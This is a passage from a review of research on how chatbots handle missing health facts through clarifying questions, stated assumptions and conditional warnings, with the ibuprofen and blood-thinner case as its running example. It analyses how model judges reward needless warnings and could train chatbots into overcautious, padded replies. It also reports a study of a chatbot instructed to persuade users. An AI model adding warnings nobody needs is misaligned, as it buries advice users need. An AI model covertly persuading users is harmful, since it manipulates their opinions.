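A chatbot that can't get the history can add conditional warnings instead, but a judge that rewards every warning will encourage too many. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges and clinicians agree on when a health answer leaves out something important. Three judge models rated answers from HealthBench and from MedExpert, a set of 540 answers to questions about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The researchers tried several sets of instructions for the judges, from a simple three-point scale to a checklist for each question.

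The judges could barely tell complete answers from incomplete ones. Excluding one comparison that DeLucia and colleagues considered circular, their scores for ranking complete answers above incomplete ones ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. Clinicians using these judges to catch 90% of the incomplete answers would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

When a judge and a clinician both rated an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician said the missing advice was to avoid weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge's assessment identified other items as missing: symptoms that should make the user stop and seek care, and conditions such as pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) that would rule out lifting. Adding only those items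 would lengthen the answer without supplying the clinician's advice.

DeLucia and colleagues also sorted the cases in which a judge faulted an answer that clinicians had accepted. In 50% to 81% of these cases, depending on the instructions, the judge faulted the answer for a gap that clinicians considered minor. In a separate group, the judge faulted answers to non-urgent questions for lacking emergency warnings, such as an explanation of when to go to hospital. The judges missed real omissions more often than they raised needless objections. Across all the tests, they passed 8,759 answers that were incomplete by the clinicians' standard and faulted 3,440 that were complete.

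Some of the unnecessary demands probably came from the instructions. On one five-point scale, an accurate answer that lacked safety-netting (advice on what to do if symptoms get worse) could score no more than 3, and DeLucia and colleagues counted anything below 4 as incomplete. A judge that followed this scale exactly would mark every answer without such advice as incomplete, even if the user had no symptoms. For HealthBench, the clinicians wrote the criteria but GPT-4.1 applied them, and by that measure 77% of the dataset's own model answers were incomplete. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also sorted the disagreements into types.

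The study tested judges rather than chatbots, so it doesn't show how often chatbots give needless warnings. But developers use model judges to train chatbots as well as to test them, and a chatbot trained on these judges' scores would learn to add warnings whether or not the user needs them. A reply about ibuprofen could then mention ulcers, asthma, pregnancy, chest pain, black stools and a dozen other possibilities. The judge would score it above a two-sentence reply about blood thinners, even if users on apixaban were more likely to notice the blood thinner warning in the shorter reply.

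## Whether people answer the questions a model asks

A clarifying question protects a user only if they reply with the missing fact. In the worked ibuprofen example, asking stopped being worthwhile once about half of users failed to reply. The evidence on how often real people reply comes mainly from small studies of chatbots and large logs of web searches.

### Google's four studies of a health chatbot

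In October 2025, Google researchers reported four studies of the Wayfinding AI in *Towards Better Health Conversations*. They had trained and instructed this chatbot to ask about the user's situation. The 163 participants brought their own health questions, such as what was causing their daily headaches. Researchers interviewed 33 of them during the first three studies and revised the chatbot after each study. The other 130 took part in the fourth study, without an interviewer.

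In Study 1, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions. One listed possible causes first and put its questions underneath. The other asked questions for at least four turns before giving any answer, and eight of the ten preferred it. One participant said it was more like talking to a doctor. All ten answered questions from the version that delayed its answer, and nine answered at least one question from the version that answered first. Answering first therefore barely reduced the number of people who replied, although people may be less likely to ignore a question when a researcher is watching.

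In Study 2, the Wayfinding AI again answered first, but its answers were longer and its questions came in the middle or at the end. Only one of ten participants directly answered a question. Others moved on to something new. One person who had asked about the best diet for a healthy scalp next asked whether lack of sleep causes vitamin deficiencies. Participants said they hadn't always noticed the questions, or hadn't thought the chatbot needed the answers. One took them as rhetorical: "They're just questions for me to ask myself and to think about."

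The researchers largely blame the long answers and the irregular placement. Another possible cause is that Study 2 included people with other kinds of questions, such as how to treat a condition they already knew they had. These people may have had less reason to supply details than someone with an unexplained symptom.

People can also like a chatbot without answering its questions. Six participants in Study 2 preferred the Wayfinding AI, and three preferred the ordinary model it was built from. Participants tended to say they valued long, comprehensive answers, even though they were more likely to skim them. A developer who looked only at preferences would have missed that nearly everyone was ignoring the questions.

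For Study 3, the researchers put the questions at the end of each reply and tested two layouts with 12 people. One layout showed the questions below the answer. The other kept the questions in the main conversation and moved the answer to a separate column on the right. Six people preferred the separate column, four preferred the single column and one had no preference. All the participants wanted the answer to be visible from the start, and some hadn't realised they could open it when it was hidden. The researchers later cite this study as evidence that better placement gets people to engage with questions again, but they report people's preferences and comments rather than how many people answered the questions.

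In Study 4, 130 people used the Wayfinding AI, with its separate column for answers, and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash model, in random order. Of the Wayfinding AI's first replies, 87.7% contained clarifying questions, compared with 8.0% of the ordinary model's. When participants compared the two directly, they preferred the Wayfinding AI for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, and how well it tailored its replies and understood their goals. They had no clear preference for ease of use, efficiency or use on a future topic.

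Conversations about the cause of a symptom averaged 4.96 turns with the Wayfinding AI and 3.29 with the ordinary model. Conversations on other topics were shorter with the Wayfinding AI (3.43 turns compared with 4.44), though that difference could be due to chance. People also supplied requested facts much more often with the Wayfinding AI, but this was almost inevitable because the ordinary model rarely asked for any.

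Study 4 changed the layout and the chatbot's behaviour together, so it can't show how much the separate column helped. It measured satisfaction but didn't test whether people made better decisions or became healthier.

### Asking several questions at once

A user can reply to every message and still leave out the decisive fact. In a sample conversation from the Google studies, someone asked about the normal range for platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. The chatbot responded with three questions, the last about medical conditions and medicines. The user answered only the first, giving a platelet count well above normal. The chatbot asked three questions in each of its next two messages, and each time the user answered only the first. When the chatbot asked about medicines again in its fourth message, the user mentioned taking hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers platelet counts.

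This is only one conversation, but it shows why counting replies can be misleading. The user replied every time, yet the chatbot had to ask about medicines twice, three messages apart. When the right answer depends on whether the user takes blood thinners, a model would do better to ask about that first, or to ask only that.

People will answer many questions in a row if each one is easy and they have a reason to continue. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), paid online workers read about a product and then helped a shopping system find it by answering "Yes", "No" or "Not sure" to its questions. After each answer, the system showed the 16 most likely products. For 53 participants, the system used the correct answer regardless of what they said, and for another 48 it used their actual answers.

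| | System used correct answers | System used participants' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions answered per product | 11.4 | 21 |
| Median number of questions answered per product | 7 | 14 |
| Wrong answers | 17.3% | 12.2% |
| Stopped because they found the product | 77% | 38% |
| Stopped because they were tired of answering | 14% | 34% |
| Stopped because the questions were irrelevant | 7% | 22% |
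| Found the system helpful | 83.9% | 66% |

When the system relied on participants' own answers, their mistakes led it away from the product, so they had to answer more questions. More participants also gave up because they were tired or found the questions irrelevant. A high number of answered questions can therefore indicate that a system is asking badly.

The averages of 11.4 and 21 are a poor guide to how many questions a chatbot can ask. Zou and colleagues paid their participants, who typically needed only about five seconds to choose an answer. *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) reports an average of 15 questions per product in a similar test with 21 crowd workers. Someone with a headache who wants to know whether to take a tablet will probably stop answering much sooner.

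Participants gave some wrong answers even though they had read the product description only moments earlier. They got a small group of questions wrong almost every time, possibly because the wording was ambiguous. "Do you take an anticoagulant?" could have the same problem for the user on apixaban. Naming warfarin and apixaban in the question would probably help.

### Clickable questions in web search

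Web search provides much larger records of what people do when they can ignore a question. Microsoft's search engine Bing showed a clarification pane above the results of some searches, with a question or heading and up to five answers to click. One question was "What version of Windows are you looking for?"

*MIMICS* (Zamani, Quispe and colleagues, 2020) contains data on 414,362 searches, each with one clarification pane that Bing had shown at least ten times. Only 71,188 of the panes (17%) received any clicks, so the share of people who clicked was probably far lower. The researchers chose the searches for variety and warn that the data doesn't represent Bing's overall click rate. About 95% of the panes used the heading "select one to refine your search", which isn't a question.

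These figures describe optional questions that appear next to an answer. The survey *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022) points out that a web searcher can skip the question and go straight to the results. If a chatbot replies only "Do you take a blood thinner?", the user has no results to read, so they have to answer, rephrase the request or leave.

A separate analysis, *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020), covered 74.6 million showings of these panes. It reports click rates only relative to the average. General wording such as "What would you like to know about ...?" drew relatively few clicks, while "Who are you shopping for?" and "What are you trying to do?" drew many more. The gap between two of the wordings was as large as 500%.

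Zamani and colleagues attribute the difference to specific wording, meaning questions that make sense only for certain searches. But Bing used different wordings for different searches, so the searches themselves could explain part of the gap. Someone shopping for a present may have more reason to click than someone looking up a film, however the question is worded.

The number of options made little difference. Panes with three, four or five options received slightly more clicks than average, and those with two received slightly fewer, perhaps because two options leave out what some people want.

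Panes for searches with several aspects, such as a search for a product that someone might want to buy or repair, received about twice as many clicks as panes for searches with several meanings. The researchers suggest that this is because one meaning often dominates, so the top result already gives most people what they want. Similarly, if a model says yes to ibuprofen and then asks about blood thinners, the user may not reply because they think they already have their answer. Recommending paracetamol for now may avoid this, because anyone who would prefer ibuprofen still has a reason to reply.

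Clicks don't show whether a question is good. In the *MIMICS* data, "What are you trying to do?" had the highest average level of clicks among the seven common wordings but the lowest quality rating from trained annotators, although they rated only three examples of it. "Which ... do you mean?" received the top quality rating but very few clicks.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which good clarifying questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them. In Bing, signs of dissatisfaction, such as quickly rewording a search, were 16.6% less common when people used the pane of clarifying questions than across the search engine as a whole. This is weak evidence that the panes helped, because people probably used them mainly when the question suited their search, and many searches had no pane.

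### Which questions people value

People may be more willing to answer if they can see what the answer will improve. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024) describes two experiments with a system that asks three questions before writing a short document, such as a letter or memo. Participants then judged two versions, one based on their request and answers and the other on the request alone.

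In the pilot study, which Tix published with Kim Binsted, eight people gave the two versions almost identical ratings. Several said the questions made them think about the document in a new way. But they saw little value in questions like "what is the name of your organization?", because the version written without their answers often left a labelled gap they could fill in themselves. They also complained that the version based on their answers sometimes just repeated what they had typed.

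Tix then changed the instructions to encourage more thoughtful questions and more original documents, and showed people the two versions side by side. In this larger experiment, also reported in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people judged 71 pairs of documents. They preferred the version based on their answers in 41 pairs and the other version in 25, and had no preference in five. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.028).

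The questions may not account for the whole advantage. Only the instructions for the version based on people's answers included a request for "creative original insights". Participants could then ask for changes to either document, and did so for 36 of the pairs. After these changes, they preferred the version based on their answers in 18 cases and the other in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people correct a first draft may therefore work about as well as asking questions first, at least for a letter whose faults they can see.

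In the exit survey, 84% of participants said they would answer questions if this led to better results, and about 60% disagreed that answering was annoying. These figures are weak evidence of how many people would reply by choice, because everyone had to answer the questions to continue. Participants requested 89 documents and abandoned 14 of them before completing the study, but they could have left at any stage, including the survey.

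The preference for thoughtful questions may not carry over to health advice. "Do you take a blood thinner?" is a plain request for information, much like asking for the name of an organisation. But a user can see that a letter is missing the organisation's name, whereas a plain yes to a question about taking ibuprofen looks complete, so the user may not see why the question matters unless the model explains.

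### Writing a question that gets a reply

In the ibuprofen example, these findings suggest keeping the provisional advice about paracetamol and explaining why the model is asking: "Paracetamol is fine for now. Ibuprofen can cause serious bleeding if you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban. Do you take one?" The message is short and ends with one specific question that the user can answer in a word. In an app, buttons for "Yes", "No" and "Not sure" could make replying easier.

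The evidence is stronger for some of these choices than for others. The main evidence for giving a short answer with the question at the end is a comparison of Studies 1 and 2, which had about ten people each and differed in other ways. The evidence for specific wording comes from clicks in millions of searches, not from typed replies. Explaining why the model is asking could plausibly help with people like those in Study 2 who didn't think the chatbot needed their answers, but none of these studies tested it. Study 1 was the only chatbot experiment that changed one of these features alone and counted how many people replied.

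### Less checking after a question

Answering a question can make people less careful with the advice that follows. Zheng and colleagues had 180 people make three everyday decisions with a chatbot, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. All participants received a prepared answer for each decision, and two of the three answers broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the chatbot might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend one that fit that preference but would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

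Participants who had answered the model's questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the flawed answers without changes, compared with 39% for the others, but they also accepted more of the correct answers (76% compared with 61%). The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and flawed answers was about the same in both groups, which suggests that the questions made people more accepting in general rather than worse at telling good answers from bad ones.

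The effect was strongest for the topics that the questions had covered. Among participants who had answered questions, 60% accepted a wrong answer when the mistake concerned one of those topics, compared with 43% when it concerned something else. They also felt that the chatbot understood them better, were more satisfied and saw less need to double-check. Only 17% said that answering took extra effort. A chatbot that asks questions would therefore get higher user ratings, but those ratings would not show that people had checked its answers less.

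Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether people relaxed because the chatbot had asked them something or because its answer then matched their preferences. The decisions were also imaginary, so people might be more careful with their own money or health. Still, the result is a concern when a model asks about the most serious exception and covers the rest with a stated assumption or a condition. A user who has just said they don't take a blood thinner may assume the model has checked everything, and skip the sentence about stomach ulcers.

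## Whether people read and correct stated assumptions

The sentence "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" does nothing for a user on apixaban who skips it. Four things have to happen before it leads that user to the right advice:

1. The user notices the assumption.
2. The user sees that it is wrong in their case.
3. The user bothers to correct it, or at least rejects the advice that depends on it.
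4. The model responds with an answer that fits the corrected fact.

The reading rate is the product of the shares of users who get through each of the first three steps. If 90% of the users on blood thinners who reach each step get through it, the reading rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With the invented values from the ibuprofen example, the stated assumption is then worth about 6.1, compared with 7.02 for a clarifying question. If 80% get through each step, the reading rate falls to 0.51 and the stated assumption is worth 3.9, slightly less than recommending paracetamol to everyone. The stated assumption is worth more than the question only if about 94% or more get through each step.

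The fourth step adds little in this example, because a user who has rejected the ibuprofen is already safe. It matters much more to someone who can't just discard a wrong answer, such as an analyst who needs a correct sales figure.

Each available experiment covers only some of these steps. Most concern data analysis, maths problems, writing or politics rather than health, so they are indirect evidence about the user on apixaban.

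### Noticing a written notice

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether people notice what they are told. In it, 1,500 adults in the UK talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice, and a second first saw a card saying they were about to talk to an AI. A third group's card also warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and then showed those instructions. People who saw a card had to stay on it for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated its main point throughout the chat.

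Afterwards, 97.8% of the second group remembered the AI label. This is poor evidence that they read it, because 29.5% of those who saw no label also said they had seen one. In the third group, 79.1% (393 of 497) remembered the warning about persuasion. That figure is more reliable, because only 1.4% of the people who saw just the AI label said they had seen such a warning.

The warning also roughly halved the chatbot's effect on people's opinions. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the warning. The label added little because 98% of those who saw no notice also realised they were talking to a chatbot, while the warning contained new information. For the same reason, "This is not medical advice" probably helps a user less than "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner", which reveals that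 blood thinners affect the answer.

A sentence in an ordinary chatbot reply lacks the warning's ten-second pause and banner, so fewer people would probably notice it. In the worked example, a conditional answer needs a reading rate of about 0.79 to match a clarifying question. Even a notice as prominent as the warning would only reach that level if everyone who remembered it also acted on it. This comparison could be too pessimistic, because some people may have read the warning and then forgotten it, whereas a chatbot's user can reread the reply.

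The warning also applied to everyone who saw it, and people could respond just by being more sceptical. An assumption that the user takes no blood thinners is false for only a few users, and to notice the error they have to connect one sentence with the tablets they take.

In a much smaller study, *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested where to put a disclaimer, collecting 378 ratings from 52 people who read short passages about money, health or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer. Others had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top. People rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The averages ranged from 3.12 to 3.40, and placement had no significant effect.

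The 3.12 came from passages about AI with no disclaimer, so people were rating the influence of something they hadn't seen. A scale that produces this result can't show whether anyone noticed the disclaimers, so the study is weak evidence about placement in either direction. Passages about AI with a banner at the top scored 3.11, and a difference of 0.01 doesn't support Todkar's further suggestion that people had become blind to banners.

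One of Todkar's participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. If many people react this way, a stated assumption could make users trust the rest of an answer more, even if they never check the assumption. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that clarifying questions made people read the answers that followed less carefully.

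### Assumptions that users can edit

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, came closer to testing stated assumptions. They recruited 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python and gave them six questions to answer with AI tools running on GPT-4 Turbo.

For one question, the AI had to find the top five highly rated products by Nivea. It failed to recognise several Nivea sub-brands and didn't extract the ratings correctly. The researchers chose and altered the data so that every question contained two difficulties like these. They ran each question ten times with each tool, and the AI never produced a correct answer without help.

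All three tools told the user what the AI was assuming:

- The chat tool listed its assumptions as fixed bullet points and immediately wrote and ran the code. To correct an assumption, the user had to send another message.
- The step-by-step tool divided the work into small steps. At each one, it showed assumptions that the user could edit before it wrote the code.
- The whole-plan tool began with editable assumptions about every relevant column of the data, followed by an editable plan and then the code.

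Each person answered two questions with each tool, which gave 108 task episodes, or 36 per tool. The researchers told participants that they were responsible for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. When someone declared a task finished with an error still in it, the researcher gave a hint and the person continued.

| | Chat tool (fixed assumptions) | Whole-plan tool (editable) | Step-by-step tool (editable) |
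|---|---|---|---|
| Declared finished with an error left | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Not solved within 15 minutes | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Average time when solved | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 10 minutes |

People felt more in control with the two editable tools and said these tools made it easier to check the AI's work and fix mistakes. Yet in 31 of the 108 episodes, participants declared the work finished when it still contained an error, and the differences between the tools could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.606).

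Editable assumptions may still help despite this result. The error rate was 36% with the chat tool and 22% with the step-by-step tool. If that difference is real, the step-by-step tool prevented more than a third of the missed errors, a valuable improvement. But with only 36 episodes per tool, the estimate is very uncertain. A rough 95% range, treating the episodes as independent, runs from 35 percentage points fewer missed errors to 7 points more. The data are therefore about as consistent with a tool that prevents nearly all missed errors as with one that does slight harm. The study would have needed about 160 episodes per tool to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 36% to 22%.

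The tools differed in several ways at once, a problem that more participants wouldn't have solved. The two editable tools also let people change the code and ask side questions about the data, and participants asked 82 such questions. Every group worked with stated assumptions, so the experiment can't show whether stating them helped.

The count of 31 cases doesn't separate failures at the first two steps, noticing an assumption and seeing that it is wrong. Someone may have skipped the relevant assumption, or read it and believed it. In one episode, a participant completed both steps. The data on Korean dramas included a genre called "Unknown", which the AI should have excluded. The participant spotted it in the summary statistics that the whole-plan tool displayed with its assumptions, and immediately changed the assumption. Showing an assumption next to the evidence for checking it may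 therefore help.

Another participant said that being able to edit assumptions made them more critical of them. In the chat tool, where the assumptions could not be edited, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical." If others behave the same way, making assumptions easy to edit could encourage people to look for mistakes as well as help them fix the ones they find. But this is one person's account of their own behaviour, and the error counts are too small to confirm it.

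The whole-plan tool showed more assumptions than the chat tool, and people found it significantly more overwhelming. One person complained that some of its assumptions about columns were irrelevant.

### Seeing that an assumption is wrong

People may need a reason to start checking an answer. For *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024), Gu, Shang and colleagues watched 22 professional analysts check an AI's work. The analysts often began by using the AI's explanation and code to work out what it had done. They checked whether the data made sense once they noticed something wrong.

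Gu and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented analyst, Alex, who asks an AI how many items bought in November were returned. The AI answers five. Alex reads its explanation, skims the code and accepts the answer. Two colleagues who do the analysis themselves get two, because the question was about distinct products and the AI had counted individual units. Five is a believable number, so it didn't prompt Alex to look at the data.

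A yes to the ibuprofen question is just as believable, so it gives the user no reason to check the box of tablets. The study covers only the first two steps, because Gu and colleagues didn't let the analysts send the AI any further messages.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to make people think about assumptions before they accepted an answer. In their experiment, 214 people reviewed five documents written by an AI, along with the plan it had followed for each one. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step, which carried over into the document. People first rated how ready the work was to use. They then did one of four things:

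- 45 people took an assumption quiz, in which they picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by choosing from a list or in their own words.
- 50 people answered "what if" questions about what would happen if the most important step changed or failed.
- 59 people did both exercises.
- 60 people did neither.

The quiz made the first step hard to miss, since nobody could continue without considering at least one assumption. Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. To measure the second step, whether people could tell that something was wrong, the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the mistake.

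People who took the quiz accepted significantly fewer flawed documents than people who answered the "what if" questions, but not significantly fewer than people who did no exercise. The "what if" group had the highest rate of overreliance, meaning the acceptance of flawed work, of all four groups. Doing better than that group is therefore weak evidence for Ghosh and colleagues' conclusion that the quiz was the most effective way to reduce overreliance. The quiz did make people more likely to change their ratings than no exercise did, but a changed rating isn't necessarily more accurate.

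The paper's appendix makes the result harder to interpret. The main text reports that the quiz group gave the most accurate feedback. In the appendix, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the quiz group's accuracy is 33%, the lowest of the four groups, compared with 52% for the group with no exercise and 58% for the group with the "what if" questions.

A coding mistake could explain the contradiction. The adjusted analysis reverses both the order of all four groups and which documents people judged most accurately. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted wrong judgements as right ones. The adjusted accuracy would then be 67% for the quiz group and 48% for the group with no exercise, which would be good evidence that the quiz helped. But the appendix gives 33% as the quiz group's accuracy, and its conclusions rely on that figure, so the published results don't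 show whether the quiz helped.

Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people as they worked, and one case shows how thinking about assumptions can help. A participant who had skimmed a draft didn't know where to begin checking it. When quizzed about assumptions, this person returned to one step of the plan and realised that the AI seemed to assume it had information that wasn't in the source document.

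Many health users should find it easier to spot a wrong assumption than these participants did. The participants had to compare a plan with up to 971 words of source material, whereas a user who knows that apixaban is a blood thinner can reject the assumption at once. But a user who doesn't know this could read the assumption carefully and still believe that it fits them.

### Telling the system that it is wrong

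Designers of automated telephone services had to deal with wrong assumptions long before chatbots, because speech recognition often made errors. Suppose a caller asks for a ticket and the system recognizes the destination as Boston. It can ask "Do you want to go to Boston?", which takes an extra turn, or "To Boston on what day?", which states the assumption inside a question the caller has to answer anyway. Researchers call the second approach implicit confirmation.

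Implicit confirmation saves time when the system has heard correctly, but a caller who was misheard has to reject the wrong destination while also being asked about the day, which can be confusing. The caller might say "No, Austin", give a day and ignore the mistake, or hesitate.

Krahmer, Swerts and Theune studied the third step, correcting an assumption, by examining the positive and negative cues that people give in reply to both kinds of confirmation. They argue that conversations would go better if systems could detect these cues and change their approach. *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) addresses the fourth step, in which the system has to use the reply. After the caller responds to a confirmation, its method updates the system's confidence in what it originally heard. The method did significantly better than the simple rules most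 systems used at the time.

Telephone callers had two advantages over chatbot users in noticing a wrong assumption. A caller hears the assumption while listening for the question, but someone reading a long reply can easily skip a sentence. Callers had also just said where they wanted to go, so a caller who had said "Austin" would notice "Boston". The user on apixaban never mentioned blood thinners, so the chatbot's assumption doesn't contradict anything in the conversation.

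A chatbot could use implicit confirmation by asking, "As you don't take a blood thinner, have you ever had a stomach ulcer?" But a user who takes the blood thinner apixaban and has never had an ulcer might just reply "No", which answers the question about ulcers but leaves the false assumption uncorrected. Asking "Do you take a blood thinner?" avoids this problem because any truthful answer reveals the fact.

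People may also leave an assumption alone because correcting it is too much trouble. In the experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, when a user changed an early assumption, the editable tools rebuilt everything after it and erased any later changes the user had made. Some participants avoided such edits for this reason. One was concerned about having to "read everything every time" they made a small change. Correcting a chatbot takes less effort, but the user still has to write a message and read a second answer.

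People do correct assumptions they find. Before building their tools, Kazemitabaar and colleagues watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT, and 36 of the participants' 301 messages corrected something the AI had assumed. The participants often had to work out the assumptions from the code. They also lost track of them as the conversation grew, and some asked for an undo button. The 36 corrections don't give a correction rate, because nobody knows how many wrong assumptions the participants missed.

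A correction also has to supply the missing fact. In Tang, Fan and colleagues' planning sessions, people often rejected a wrong plan without doing so. Stating the assumption should make this less common because it names the fact in question. For example, a user on a blood thinner who reads "I'm assuming you don't take a blood thinner" knows what to correct, which they might not if they only felt that the advice was wrong.

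### Getting a corrected answer

In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) asked 80 participants to each check solutions to four maths word problems by the model Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the solutions were wrong. One group read the model's ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other read a structured version in which each step stated its goal, what it took as given and its result, with links to the earlier steps it relied on. When participants judged a solution to be wrong, they wrote a correction and the model produced a new answer.

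| | Ordinary reasoning | Structured reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that people judged correctly, on average | 68% | 62% |
| People who recognised at least one wrong solution | 24 of 43 | 13 of 37 |
| Wrong solutions that these people's feedback put right, on average | 60% | 36% |

Someone who called every solution correct without checking would have scored 50% on the first measure, and neither group did much better. The group given the structured version did worse on all three measures, though Schröppel found no significant difference in people's judgements or in the success of their corrections. The difference in how many people recognised a wrong solution could also be due to chance.

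Multiplying the last two rows gives an upper limit on the share of wrong solutions that people corrected. This was about a third with ordinary reasoning (24/43 × 0.60) and about an eighth with structured reasoning (13/37 × 0.36). The true shares could be lower, because someone who recognised one wrong solution may have missed the other.

These people had good reason to look for mistakes, because their task was to check the solutions and the best performers received a bonus. Someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen expects a correct answer and isn't looking for errors. But these figures aren't estimates of how often people read the assumptions stated in health advice, because finding a mistake in a maths solution means following the reasoning, which is harder than remembering which medicines you take.

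People rated the structured version as more useful and easier to use, but it didn't help them find or fix more mistakes. With the editable data analysis tools, people similarly felt more in control but didn't make significantly fewer errors. As with clarifying questions, high user ratings don't show that people are better protected. In a separate test of the two formats, the structured solutions were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure.

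The model can also ignore a correction that the user has made. Kazemitabaar and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo sometimes appeared to ignore an assumption that a user had edited, and they suggest that a model can easily miss a small change among many other instructions. Current models probably follow such changes more reliably, and a new message such as "I take apixaban" is harder to miss than one edited line in a long prompt.

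Attempts to correct a model's work can still fail, though. *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports on 60 sessions in which 20 people with no training in data visualisation made charts with ChatGPT. Some participants did little checking and got stuck in repeated, failed attempts to fix problems. The problems recorded included important decisions that ChatGPT didn't disclose, such as how it had combined the figures. Total profit and average profit can point an investor towards different choices, and a beginner has little chance of noticing which one a chart shows if the chart isn't labelled.

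Lee and colleagues also recorded unrequested changes, such as new colours when the user had asked only for a different axis scale. A corrected answer can contain new unstated assumptions, so the user has to check it again. If someone replies that they take apixaban and the model recommends paracetamol, the new advice may rest on the unstated assumption that they don't have liver disease.

### Making an assumption easier to check

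None of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive a stated assumption, a conditional answer or a clarifying question and then compared how many in each group avoided a mistake. Without that comparison, the case for any wording depends on which of the four steps it makes easier or removes.

Naming warfarin and apixaban in a stated assumption, as in a clarifying question, helps users who don't know the term "blood thinner". If the answer adds "If you do take one, don't take ibuprofen", users who take one don't have to write back to stay safe. Adding "Take paracetamol instead" also gives them the corrected answer, which removes the fourth step and turns the stated assumption into a conditional answer.

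The main advantage of asking a clarifying question without giving an answer is that a user who overlooks the question has no advice to follow. This advantage disappears if the model answers first, as it did in Google's second chatbot study, where nearly all the participants left the questions unanswered.

An app could also put a "That's wrong" button beside each assumption, which would make assumptions easier to correct. It might also encourage people to question them, but the evidence for that is one participant's comment about editable assumptions. Buttons would work best with one or two assumptions, since a long list could overwhelm people, as the whole-plan tool did.

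The position of the assumption may matter too. Participants in the data analysis experiment often wanted to see a result first, so some users will probably skip an assumption that comes before the answer. If it comes after the answer, they may already have stopped reading. The model can avoid both problems by putting the condition in the same sentence as the advice. In "If you don't take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban, yes", the user has to read through the condition to get to the "yes".

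## What developers instruct and what deployed systems do

Companies publish rules for how their models should deal with missing facts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a set of instructions that OpenAI trains its models to follow. One rule is headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". It allows a model to ask a question, state its assumptions, guess the most likely meaning, or say what further information would improve the answer. The model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the inconvenience of a question, and it should usually attempt the task. The ibuprofen calculation makes the same comparison, but the rule provides no numbers, so the model has to judge for itself how harmful a wrong yes would be.

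In the February 2025 version, the rule was a guideline, as thezvi notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Guidelines are the weakest of OpenAI's five levels of instruction, and a user or app developer can override them without mentioning them. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. By the same logic, a user who writes "just tell me yes or no" may have told the model not to ask about their medicines.

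A shorter version of the rule has more force because OpenAI places it at the top level, which nobody outside the company can override. If the user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", and state assumptions and ask questions as appropriate. For ibuprofen, a conditional answer is robust, and recommending paracetamol is a fairly safe guess. A plain yes isn't a safe guess, even though it is probably the most likely one.

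Another top-level rule could push a model towards that plain yes. OpenAI wants the model to assume that users have the goals and preferences of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. This saves time on matters of taste, but Park and colleagues showed that guessing from the majority can leave the same minority badly served every time. The average person with a headache doesn't take apixaban, so a model that assumes an average user would overlook the people who do. OpenAI's wording covers goals and preferences rather than medical facts, but a model could easily learn to assume that users are average in other ways too.

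OpenAI also describes how a fact can be lost after the user has supplied it. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system cuts part of it, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Someone who mentioned apixaban at the start of a long conversation could reasonably think the model has taken it into account.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company asks Claude to seek clarification in cases of genuine ambiguity and warns against assuming too much about what users want. Like OpenAI's top-level rule, this wording fits unclear requests better than missing facts. The ibuprofen question isn't ambiguous, so a model could follow both rules exactly and never ask about blood thinners.

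Published rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior", but the spec's October 2025 version states that "production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Rules for agents

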